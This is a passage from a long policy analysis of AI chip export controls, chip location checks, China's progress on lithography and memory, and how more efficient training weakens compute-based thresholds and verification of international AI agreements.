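The last example took longer than TSMC usually needs to build a fab. The 12-month gap also mattered, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that the US didn't restrict until October 2023. Once officials have written a rule, however, they can put it into force within days. Much of the delay is political or comes from officials not seeing the problem, so governments could shorten it by preparing rules in advance.

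Some rules don't last long enough to have an effect. The US published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licenses, in January 2025. Four months later it said it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

### Checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act would combat smuggling by requiring a way to check where exported AI chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to introduce the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, arguing that only random or very short-notice visits would stop owners from moving chips before the inspectors arrive.

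A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending a message that only that chip can answer correctly and timing the reply. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Network congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip that stops answering might be broken, disconnected or smuggled, so an inspector would still have to investigate.

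The industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing. Their reported answer is more believable than the association's because it went against the industry's interest, but it is little evidence of how well the checks would resist tampering.

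Checks that come with new chips spread only as fast as those chips do. Suppose every new chip from a given date carries a check on its location or use, and no old chips are retired. If the stock of chips doubles every year, the share with a check after n years is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The second row uses the earlier flat-sales example, in which the starting stock is 1.67 times a year's sales.

| Share of chips with a check | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
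|---|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every year | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Chip sales stay flat | 37% | 54% | 64% |

If the check needs new circuits, designing a future chip that includes it would probably add two years or more to the delay. If Congress passed a law at the end of 2026 and designers took two years, about half of all chips would have the check at the end of 2029 and seven-eighths at the end of 2031. A check in software or firmware, the basic software stored on a chip, would be quicker to introduce. It could also reach older chips, but only if their owners installed it, which smugglers would not do.

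Even 87.5% leaves many chips without a check, because the old chips stay in use. After three years of doubling, the remaining 12.5% is as large as the whole stock at the start. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 100 million H100-equivalents without a check will be in use by the end of 2027. That is over 3,000 times as many as a three-month training run of 10^26 operations requires.

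### Keeping a lead, verifying an agreement or slowing down

Most current controls aim to preserve a national lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Even leaky controls can serve this aim, since any shortage slows a rival.

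Verifying an international agreement is much harder. Sastry and colleagues suggest a registry that tracks AI chips as they change owners, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and ways to check what chips are doing without revealing the customer's data. The small number of leading-edge fabs would help, because inspectors could count chips there.

The registry would have to be almost complete. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, for three months. A registry that missed 1% of chips would miss enough for five such runs at once. An agreement aimed at much larger projects would be easier to verify, though more efficient training keeps reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model.

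The third aim is to slow AI development at home as well as abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

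Export controls and limits on fabs are far too slow to enforce a 90-day wait. A government would have to act on AI companies and their data centers, where inspectors could check whether a company was using its new model for research. Controls on chip supply are better suited to slowing progress over several years. Under Tadepalli's formula, halving a company's research compute would slow its research by about a quarter while people did the work, but by half once AI did it. Limits on compute would therefore become more effective as AI took over research, if the formula still held.

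### Where the three aims conflict

Export controls that protect a lead can make an agreement harder to verify. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls increase international tension and give the target country a stronger reason to make its own chips. Chips from a separate Chinese supply chain would not pass through TSMC or ASML, so inspectors would need access to Chinese fabs. Smuggled chips also make verification harder, because their owners have a strong reason to keep them off a registry.

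A system designed to stop smuggling would also need major changes before two rivals could rely on it to check an agreement. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, but most of the world's AI compute is in the US, and an agreement would have to cover that too. China would be unlikely to trust a check that only the US could read or switch off, and US companies would object to foreign inspectors seeing their research.

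Downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading ones, so a company that waited 90 days might lose most of its advantage. The loss could be smaller, since followers learn from the leader's releases and would have less to copy. A large lead in chips would also make waiting safer, so someone could support both strict export controls and a slower pace at home.

Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's position is contradictory, because he fears that AI could escape human control but also wants the US to stay ahead in building it. Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how large a lead it needs and for how long. Without an answer, any lead can seem too small to give up some of it for safety. A government could avoid this by deciding in advance how much of its lead it would give up and what China would have to do in return.

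Commercial aims complicate government control of chips. Huang argues in his testimony that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. But each chip sold to a rival reduces America's lead, and a government that earns a 25% tariff on those sales has less reason to stop them.

### Signs of new capacity years in advance

Long lead times let governments see new chip capacity coming, because the construction of a large fab is very hard to hide. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes an Intel fab in Arizona that needed 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bars, 21,000 tons of structural steel and a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads.

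Machine orders give a more precise forecast. Governments could use ASML's order book and Dutch export licenses to see which companies will be able to expand in 2028 and 2029. Investors and suppliers already see some of this information, but ASML publishes few details about individual customers.

The forecast would still be incomplete, because governments couldn't tell from machine orders how much compute each wafer will provide or who will buy the chips. They would also have less warning about fabs that use machines bought before monitoring began. But the uncertainty is much smaller than for software, where a company could make a major advance without any outward sign.

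The lead times that give this advance notice would also delay the effect of a new agreement to limit equipment orders. If governments agreed in December 2026 to cap orders for EUV machines, those already on order would still arrive during 2027, and the fabs would take another year or two to reach full output with them. The cap would barely affect the supply of AI chips before 2029. To slow the growth of compute sooner, governments would have to limit chip production at existing fabs or how data centers may use the chips.

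## How long it would take to build a chip supply outside the controls

Controls on chipmaking machines stop working once the excluded country can make its own machines. China, the main case, could produce over a million AI chips a year in 2026, but it printed them on Dutch machines, and many of the chips needed foreign memory. A new fab takes two to three years to build, but developing domestic replacements for the machines inside it could take more than ten.

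### What China could make in late 2026

Three analyses cover most of the supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) deals with chipmaking machines. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when Chinese lithography machines will be in wide commercial use.

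| Step | China in late 2026 | Gap with the leaders | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | About 5 built in 2026 | ASML deploys about 130 a year | 7 nm-capable machines in wide use around 2035 |
| EUV machines | A prototype that makes light but no chips | ASML can build about 65 a year | Wide use in the late 2030s or later |
| Other equipment | Over 40% of Chinese purchases in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement | Varies by machine | New fab capacity must use at least half domestic equipment |
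| Leading-edge wafers | 7 nm-class chips from SMIC | Half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm | Still about half in 2030 |
| HBM | First HBM3E, at low yields | Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply | 11 times as much in 2028 |
| AI chip design | Huawei's Ascend 950, about half an H100 | Nvidia's B300 is nearly 7 times as fast | Three to four years behind until at least 2030 |

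Memory is the most pressing shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of them with slower memory in place of HBM. Of the rest, 430,000 are older 910C chips with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. If each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, the chips with foreign HBM provide roughly 44% of the year's 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Chinese memory makers will have to replace it before Huawei's output can grow much.

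Most of that job falls to CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Hess (2026) reported in October, in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, that only 20% to 30% of the company's HBM3E worked. A company with competitors would probably wait for better yields before starting production. But CXMT could increase output quickly, since raising yields from 25% to 75% would triple it without a new fab. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

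Even the large improvement that Epoch AI forecasts for 2028 would leave Huawei far behind. Nvidia would have 11 times as much HBM and get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia (1/11 × 1/9). If it also smuggled ten times as much HBM as China produced, it would reach about 11%.

It's less clear whether China is short of wafers too. Liang and Li consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). But SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop limiting Ascend production. It conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027.

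A rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis on Huawei. An Ascend 950 has two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 400 mm² each, and about 140 dies fit on a wafer. Making 1.5 million chips a year would take only 3,600 wafers a month if half the dies work, or 18,000 if a tenth do. The other designers may well struggle to get enough wafers, because Huawei also needs them for its phones. SMIC is also slow. JPMorgan estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the packaged chip, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

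These limits constrain Huawei's chip designs. Huawei shrank the dies in the Ascend 950, probably because small dies yield better on SMIC's process. As a result, the chip has about half as much processor silicon as Nvidia's B300. Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by linking more of them, up to 384 in one system. It also brought its next model, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to the Chinese state media article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). But good design can't do much about transistor density. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend built that way is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

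Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, which removes material from the wafer, and deposition, which adds it. Naura, the largest of them, was the world's fifth-largest seller of chipmaking equipment in 2025. But in March 2026 Naura's head joined other industry leaders in calling China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. In July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion DUV machines. The output is small for mass production, at five machines, with about 20 planned for 2027. The first ones go to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong for testing. The machines reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm by printing each layer in several passes, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy.

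China's own lithography machines aren't fully outside the controls. Many of their critical parts come from Japan, and *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship Chinese machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

China's EUV program is at a much earlier stage. Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, partly from components of older ASML systems, according to a December 2025 Reuters report summarized by TrendForce. By September 2026 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. One Chinese team's light source reaches about 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production machines. Mirrors may be an even bigger problem, since only Zeiss can currently make them precisely enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*.

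### From a prototype to a large supply

Forecasts of when China will reach lithography milestones range from late 2026 to 2044, largely because they refer to different milestones. Some of the figures below come from the bank UBS, quoted in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), and from Citrini, an investment research firm quoted by Tom's Hardware.

| Forecast | What would happen | When |
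|---|---|---|
| Citrini | First Chinese immersion DUV machines enter volume production | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Chip fabs use Chinese DUV machines for 7 nm on a large scale | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028, though Reuters' sources find 2030 more realistic |
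| UBS | Chinese EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Chip fabs use Chinese EUV machines for 5 nm on a large scale | 2037–2044 |

Most of these can be true at once. ASML itself had EUV machines that one could call pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019.

The AI Futures Project bases its dates for China on ASML's history. It matches China's best DUV prototype of 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nm eight years after that, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production after 11 years. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China. Comparing the two countries' whole industries gives a wider range of 2032 to 2038. The news of July 2026 barely changes these dates. Tom's Hardware likens the Chinese design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which the AI Futures Project dates to 2009. ASML and TSMC reached the 7 nm milestones six and nine years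 after that, which gives 2032 to 2035 when counted from 2026.

The Shenzhen EUV prototype most closely matches the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so at the same pace China would reach that stage in 2037–2039.

One company's history is weak evidence, and China has both advantages and disadvantages compared with ASML. Its engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's early attempts to make EUV light from xenon. China also has former ASML employees, stolen documents and plenty of state money. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and other suppliers that were already the best in the world, and it refined its machines together with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Chinese firms make less than 1% of even the older light-sensitive coatings that DUV lithography needs. The state-backed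 toolmaker SMEE has worked on lithography since 2002 and still has no commercial immersion machine.

Chinese claims about EUV also need some caution. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* mentioned reports that Huawei wanted to make 5 nm chips with EUV by 2026, but this didn't happen. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex promised to bring an EUV light source to market within three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspected that such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade the US to lift its controls. But CSIS warns that China could also hide a real advance for one or two years.

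SMIC doesn't have to wait for any of this to make chips good enough to train frontier models, because it can use the ASML machines it already has. By the earlier estimate, 32,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in three months. About 64,000 Ascend 950s could do the same if Huawei's software used them equally well, so the 240,000 with Chinese HBM would be enough for three such runs at once. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a new model on Huawei chips despite months of trying.

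CSIS argues that China can compete by concentrating its compute in one lab. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if smuggled chips were a third of the total, as Epoch AI estimates. Huawei's production in 2026 adds almost another million. Half of the combined stock would give a single lab about 1.4 million, slightly more than Anthropic had in December 2025. China could therefore keep one lab perhaps a year behind the leaders in compute, but this would leave much less for everyone else in the country. Concentrating compute this way gets harder to repeat as long as the leaders' compute grows faster than China's.

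Rivaling the output of TSMC's customers would take the longest. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents would take 46 million Ascend 950s. If half the dies worked, making them would require about 110,000 wafers a month, nearly twice SMIC's estimated capacity, along with HBM that China can't make. So DUV could in principle produce a great deal of compute, but only with many more machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all types between 2021 and 2024. At 20 a year, Chinese toolmakers would need nine years to build as many.

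EUV production would also have to grow. If a Chinese toolmaker built 5 commercial machines in the first year and doubled its output every year, it would have built 315 after six years, more than the roughly 260 that ASML plans for 2026 to 2028. Fabs would then need another one to two years to reach full output with the last of the Chinese machines.

| Milestone for Chinese EUV | At ASML's pace | Twice as fast |
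|---|---|---|
| Prototype that produces EUV light | 2025 | 2025 |
| Commercial production of 5 nm chips | 2037–2039 | 2031–2032 |
| About 300 machines at full output | 2044–2047 | 2038–2040 |

These dates assume that China builds the fabs while it waits for the machines. If it started only once the machines worked, construction would add as much as two or three years. Even in the faster case, about seven years pass between the first commercial chips and a supply that could rival what TSMC's customers get today, and their supply will have improved by then.

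### Whether chip policy can matter in time

In 2025, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that chip production policy fails whether takeoff is near or distant. If takeoff happens before about 2028, the fabs that matter already exist. If AI develops gradually, chips will go wherever they earn the most. An export ban works like a high tax, so people will smuggle chips when the profits exceed the added cost. He also thought cheap electricity could make up for inefficient chips, since a chip a quarter as efficient can still be worth running if power costs less than a quarter as much.

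Critics who work on export policy replied that this argument ignores the years up to about 2035, when many of them expect AI to have its largest effects. Controls on chips and on chipmaking machines can both affect models within that period. The controls also don't have to be perfect. If the US has ten times as much compute as China, it can run ten times as many AI agents even when both have equally good models. Cheap electricity doesn't make up for that difference if a country can't get enough chips to use it.

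Manheim came to accept that his choice between short and long timelines was too simple, and that controls imposed in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027 or 2030. He had treated chips as ordinary commodities, but later agreed that buyers care where a chip was made because nobody can fully check it for hidden backdoors. He also conceded that rented compute is a worse substitute for owned chips than he had thought. He concluded that export controls probably matter.

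He did not concede that subsidizing fabs in the US or its allies would matter. He also did not accept that the advantage is worth pursuing, since a fight over hardware could make it harder for countries to cooperate against losing control of AI. He expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production after 2035. One critic doubted this, citing a forecast that China would buy $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, while the US, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would together buy about $70 billion. But Goldman Sachs expects China's purchases to reach $60.7 billion in 2028.

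On controls, the evidence from 2026 mostly favors the critics. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and the best lithography forecasts extend well past 2030. Manheim's point about timing still holds for new policies. A fab subsidy or a ban on machines passed in December 2026 would have almost no effect on a takeoff in 2027. But the EUV ban of 2019 and the chip controls of 2022 have already kept China's compute stock small, so they would matter even in a takeoff that came too soon for new rules to influence.

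### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

A common objection to the controls is that they push China to make what it can no longer buy. This is plausible in lithography, because a toolmaker needs to see its machines process real wafers to find their faults, and a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has no reason to put up with an inferior machine. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to use homegrown lithography in its fabs. Two years later, SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine.

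Sales figures also support the objection. The domestic share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. The memory maker YMTC bought roughly half its equipment from US suppliers before the US restricted it in 2022, and is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese machines. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Chinese AI companies have few other places to buy chips, since Nvidia's market share in China has fallen to zero, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

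But China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 to build lithography machines and made EUV a national goal in 2015. The controls also deprive Chinese toolmakers of things they need, such as foreign parts and the other advanced machines required to test a lithography system properly. Lithography, where access to the best foreign machines is tightest, had a domestic share of only 18% in 2025, mostly in older technology and packaging. It is also the hardest step, so the low share doesn't prove that the controls slow China's progress. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, China made its 7 nm chips with stockpiled ASML machines, and recent Chinese efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the gap.

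People who raise this objection also tend to confuse self-sufficiency with total supply. Suppose a country imports 100 chips and makes 10. After an export ban, it smuggles in 20 and makes 20. The domestic share of its supply rises from 9% to 50%, but its total supply falls by almost two-thirds. China's situation looks similar. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times everything Huawei will make that year with foreign memory.

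The controls could still backfire if they bring forward the date at which China can expand chip production without foreign machines. The US might then gain a delay of several years now but lose its leverage in the 2030s. Nobody knows how much earlier that date would come, because nobody can observe a China without controls. Relaxing the controls might not help much, because China now requires half of the equipment for new capacity to be domestic, whatever the US does. Observers quoted by Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, call the shift irreversible. The article is from state media, which has reason to present the controls as pointless, but if the observers are right, selling China more chips would not stop it from building its own.

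### Retaliation through raw materials

China can also retaliate against the supply chain it depends on by restricting exports of metals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and precision motors, and produces nearly all its gallium, which goes into some specialized chips. In August 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after the US announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of both metals to the US.

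In October 2025 China went much further, claiming authority over foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The new rules resembled the US Foreign Direct Product Rule and singled out advanced chips for special review. At the end of that month, the two governments agreed to a truce. In November, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the US suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Retaliation had thus weakened a US export control within weeks, while Chinese EUV lithography had not yet produced any chips.

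This leverage is also temporary. Chipmakers need fairly small amounts of these materials, so they can stockpile them, and buyers can often get them through third countries. New mines and refineries take years to open, as fabs do, but their technology is far easier to master than EUV. The threat is therefore probably strongest over the next several years, which is also when the controls on machines have the most effect.

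### How AI could change the estimate

AI could speed up the work of copying ASML's machines. The AI Futures Project notes that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated labs could run the rest faster. The project does not estimate the size of the effect and calls it a large source of uncertainty. The speed-ups measured so far, such as by METR at Anthropic, are in AI research, where experiments run on computers.

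How much time AI saves depends on how much of the remaining work has to happen in the physical world. At ASML's pace, China would need about ten more years from the end of 2026 to reach commercial EUV production. Suppose AI makes some of that work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Share of the ten years that AI speeds up | Time left | Commercial EUV production |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 7.8 years | 2034 |
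| Half | 5.5 years | 2032 |
| Three-quarters | 3.3 years | 2030 |

No published evidence shows which row is closest to the truth. Polishing mirrors, testing light sources for thousands of hours and tracing defects on real wafers are physical processes that take time. The last row therefore looks optimistic if AI is only about as good as today's. China would still have to build hundreds of machines, too.

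It is also uncertain whether AI would help China, as the follower, more than it helps the leaders. China has the advantage of copying something known to work, and it can download AI models only a few months behind the best. AI could also make it easier to steal ASML's designs, which Chinese hackers have already targeted several times. The leaders have working machines, far more compute for running AI, and decades of production data that no outsider has. They could use AI to improve their own lithography, which would leave China a generation or more behind again by the time it mass-produced the equivalent of a 2020 machine.

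## How more efficient training weakens control over chips

Chip controls can also become less effective while chips stay scarce. If better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips, the chips already installed may be enough, even if no new fabs are built.

Take the earlier example of a training run of 10^26 operations. Over 100 days, it needs about 29,000 H100s, at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a constant factor each year, the number of chips falls with it:

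| Chips needed for the same result | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| After 1 year | 9,600 | 4,800 | 1,400 |
| After 2 years | 3,200 | 800 | 72 |
| After 3 years | 1,100 | 130 | 4 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 216 in three years, which is how long a new fab can take to start production. In the earlier middle case without new fabs, the world's compute stock grew only 5.5-fold over the same period. Better algorithms would therefore help someone reach that level far more than extra chips would.

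Rules based on a number of chips can become outdated just as quickly. The US limit on renting compute to Chinese companies allows about 760 H100s per data center, far too few for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. At the sixfold rate, a cluster of that size could produce the same result after about two years, and at the threefold rate after a little over three. A group that can wait 300 days instead of 100 needs only a third as many chips.

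### Why followers need less compute than leaders

How fast the compute requirement falls depends on whose progress is measured. The frontier rate describes how much compute better algorithms save the developers of the most capable models. The catch-up rate describes how fast the minimum compute needed to reproduce an already achieved capability falls.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

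C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models in the same family share methods but differ in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

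The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. The most capable models don't always have the best algorithms, because a company can also take the lead by spending a lot of compute on mediocre ones. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

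One can measure catch-up without estimating k. For each level of benchmark performance, one can find the least training compute any model has used to reach it so far and track how quickly that minimum falls.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3× | Not compared here |
| Most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 6× | 1–50× |
| Models with the best algorithms (Ho and colleagues) | 9× | 3–40× |
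| Catch-up, in an appendix to the same paper | 10× | 2–400× |
| Catch-up, models released 2023–2025 | 16–60×, depending on the average used | 2–200× |

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about fortyfold a year.

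Followers catch up faster partly because they can learn from the leader's model. They can train on its answers, a method called distillation, and they already know that the capability is possible. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute for a distilled model's final training run doesn't include the compute the first developer used.

The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed. In one comparison, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass a certain score, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with much less compute. The difference arose because Anthropic used its chips more efficiently than xAI, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

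Some of the measured catch-up overstates the real saving, because developers prepare their models for popular benchmarks and newer models often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. After allowing for this, about twentyfold a year is a plausible central estimate, but the range is so wide that a policy should not depend on it. The fastest rates cannot continue for long. It is hard to believe that four chips could reproduce one of the largest training runs of 2026, as the last column of the first table ends by showing.

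Algorithms that help only in large runs would also slow the decline. Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale, but they acknowledge that the saving could be larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. A group with a few hundred chips would then gain less than shown in the table.

Governments should use the catch-up rate to plan for dangerous capabilities that have already appeared in a leading model. The frontier rate is the better guide to how soon leading developers could reach the next dangerous capability without more chips.

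### Thresholds that miss efficient developers

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish warned in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

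Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25. The tenfold cut would make up for about 15 months of progress if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 25 months if it improves threefold, after which regulators would have to cut the threshold again.

IT之家 also reports that Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently. A compute threshold fails to cover the most efficient developers first, and they may have some of the most capable models.

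Each cut also brings in more developers. At 10^25 operations, a 100-day run needs about 2,900 chips, which is still a large and expensive cluster. If efficiency improves sixfold a year for three years, the equivalent of today's 10^26 run would need 130 chips. Many universities and ordinary companies could own that many, and regulators could hardly inspect them all.

A limit on capability avoids this problem. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's description of the idea, no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Better algorithms can't get a company around such a limit, because it applies to the loss a model reaches, however little compute the training used. But enforcing the limit requires knowing that a company is training a model, which is hardest to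 detect when the cluster is small and secret.

### What smaller runs mean for an international agreement

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, open all AI research to each other and the public, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Publishing algorithms would help anyone with a hidden cluster, so the plan depends on finding nearly all the chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips using the size of data centers and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

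In December 2026, backslashN argued that Anthropic's small training runs were bad news for Plan A and for most other agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A assumes that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the published algorithms. If training a frontier model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be.

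At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% of the world's chips would have been enough for eight of the 29,000-chip runs at once. After one year of sixfold efficiency gains, the same chips could do about 50 such runs, and after two years about 300. These counts overstate the danger, since the missing chips would belong to many owners and someone would have to gather them without attracting attention. But after a year, a single owner would need only 2% of the missing chips to do one run.

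Two replies in the same thread limit the conclusion. Nesov points out that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that training Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut the compute needed about threefold, so reproducing it would still take 10^26. Another commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A's developers had thought, so a pause could not last as long. Both can be right, because a threefold saving brings forward the date at which a hidden cluster becomes dangerous, and later savings would make it earlier still.

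### What more chips still buy

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. If everyone's training becomes six times as efficient, a company with 100 times as many chips as its rival can still do 100 times as much training. It reaches each new capability first, and the rival follows only when the compute requirement has fallen far enough for its own chips to meet it.

The length of this delay follows from the same arithmetic. If the leader has R times as many chips and efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, a rival with a fixed stock and access to the same methods can reproduce the leader's result after

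t = ln R / ln g

years.

| Leader's advantage in chips | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

The US received about seven times as much of the recent growth in compute as China. That would give it a lead of about 13 months at the sixfold rate, but only eight months at the twentyfold rate. Export controls can therefore still protect a national lead, but they can't permanently keep a rival from a capability that the leader already has. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for almost 70 of the 29,000-chip runs.

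The delay also helps against misuse if people use it well. A government that sees a leading model find software flaws or help design a pathogen has some months or years to fix the software or prepare vaccines before much smaller groups have the same capabilities. The delay helps little against threats that have no good defense.

This reply is much weaker if the leaders stop. In Plan A's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the monitored projects use roughly 100 million for research. If all algorithms are public and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, this 200-fold advantage delays the covert project by about three years. The covert project stays behind if the monitored projects keep advancing, but it catches up and passes them if they halt for a decade while algorithms keep improving. An agreement to stop therefore also needs either limits on algorithmic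 research or a much more complete search for hidden chips.

### How many chips it takes to find better algorithms

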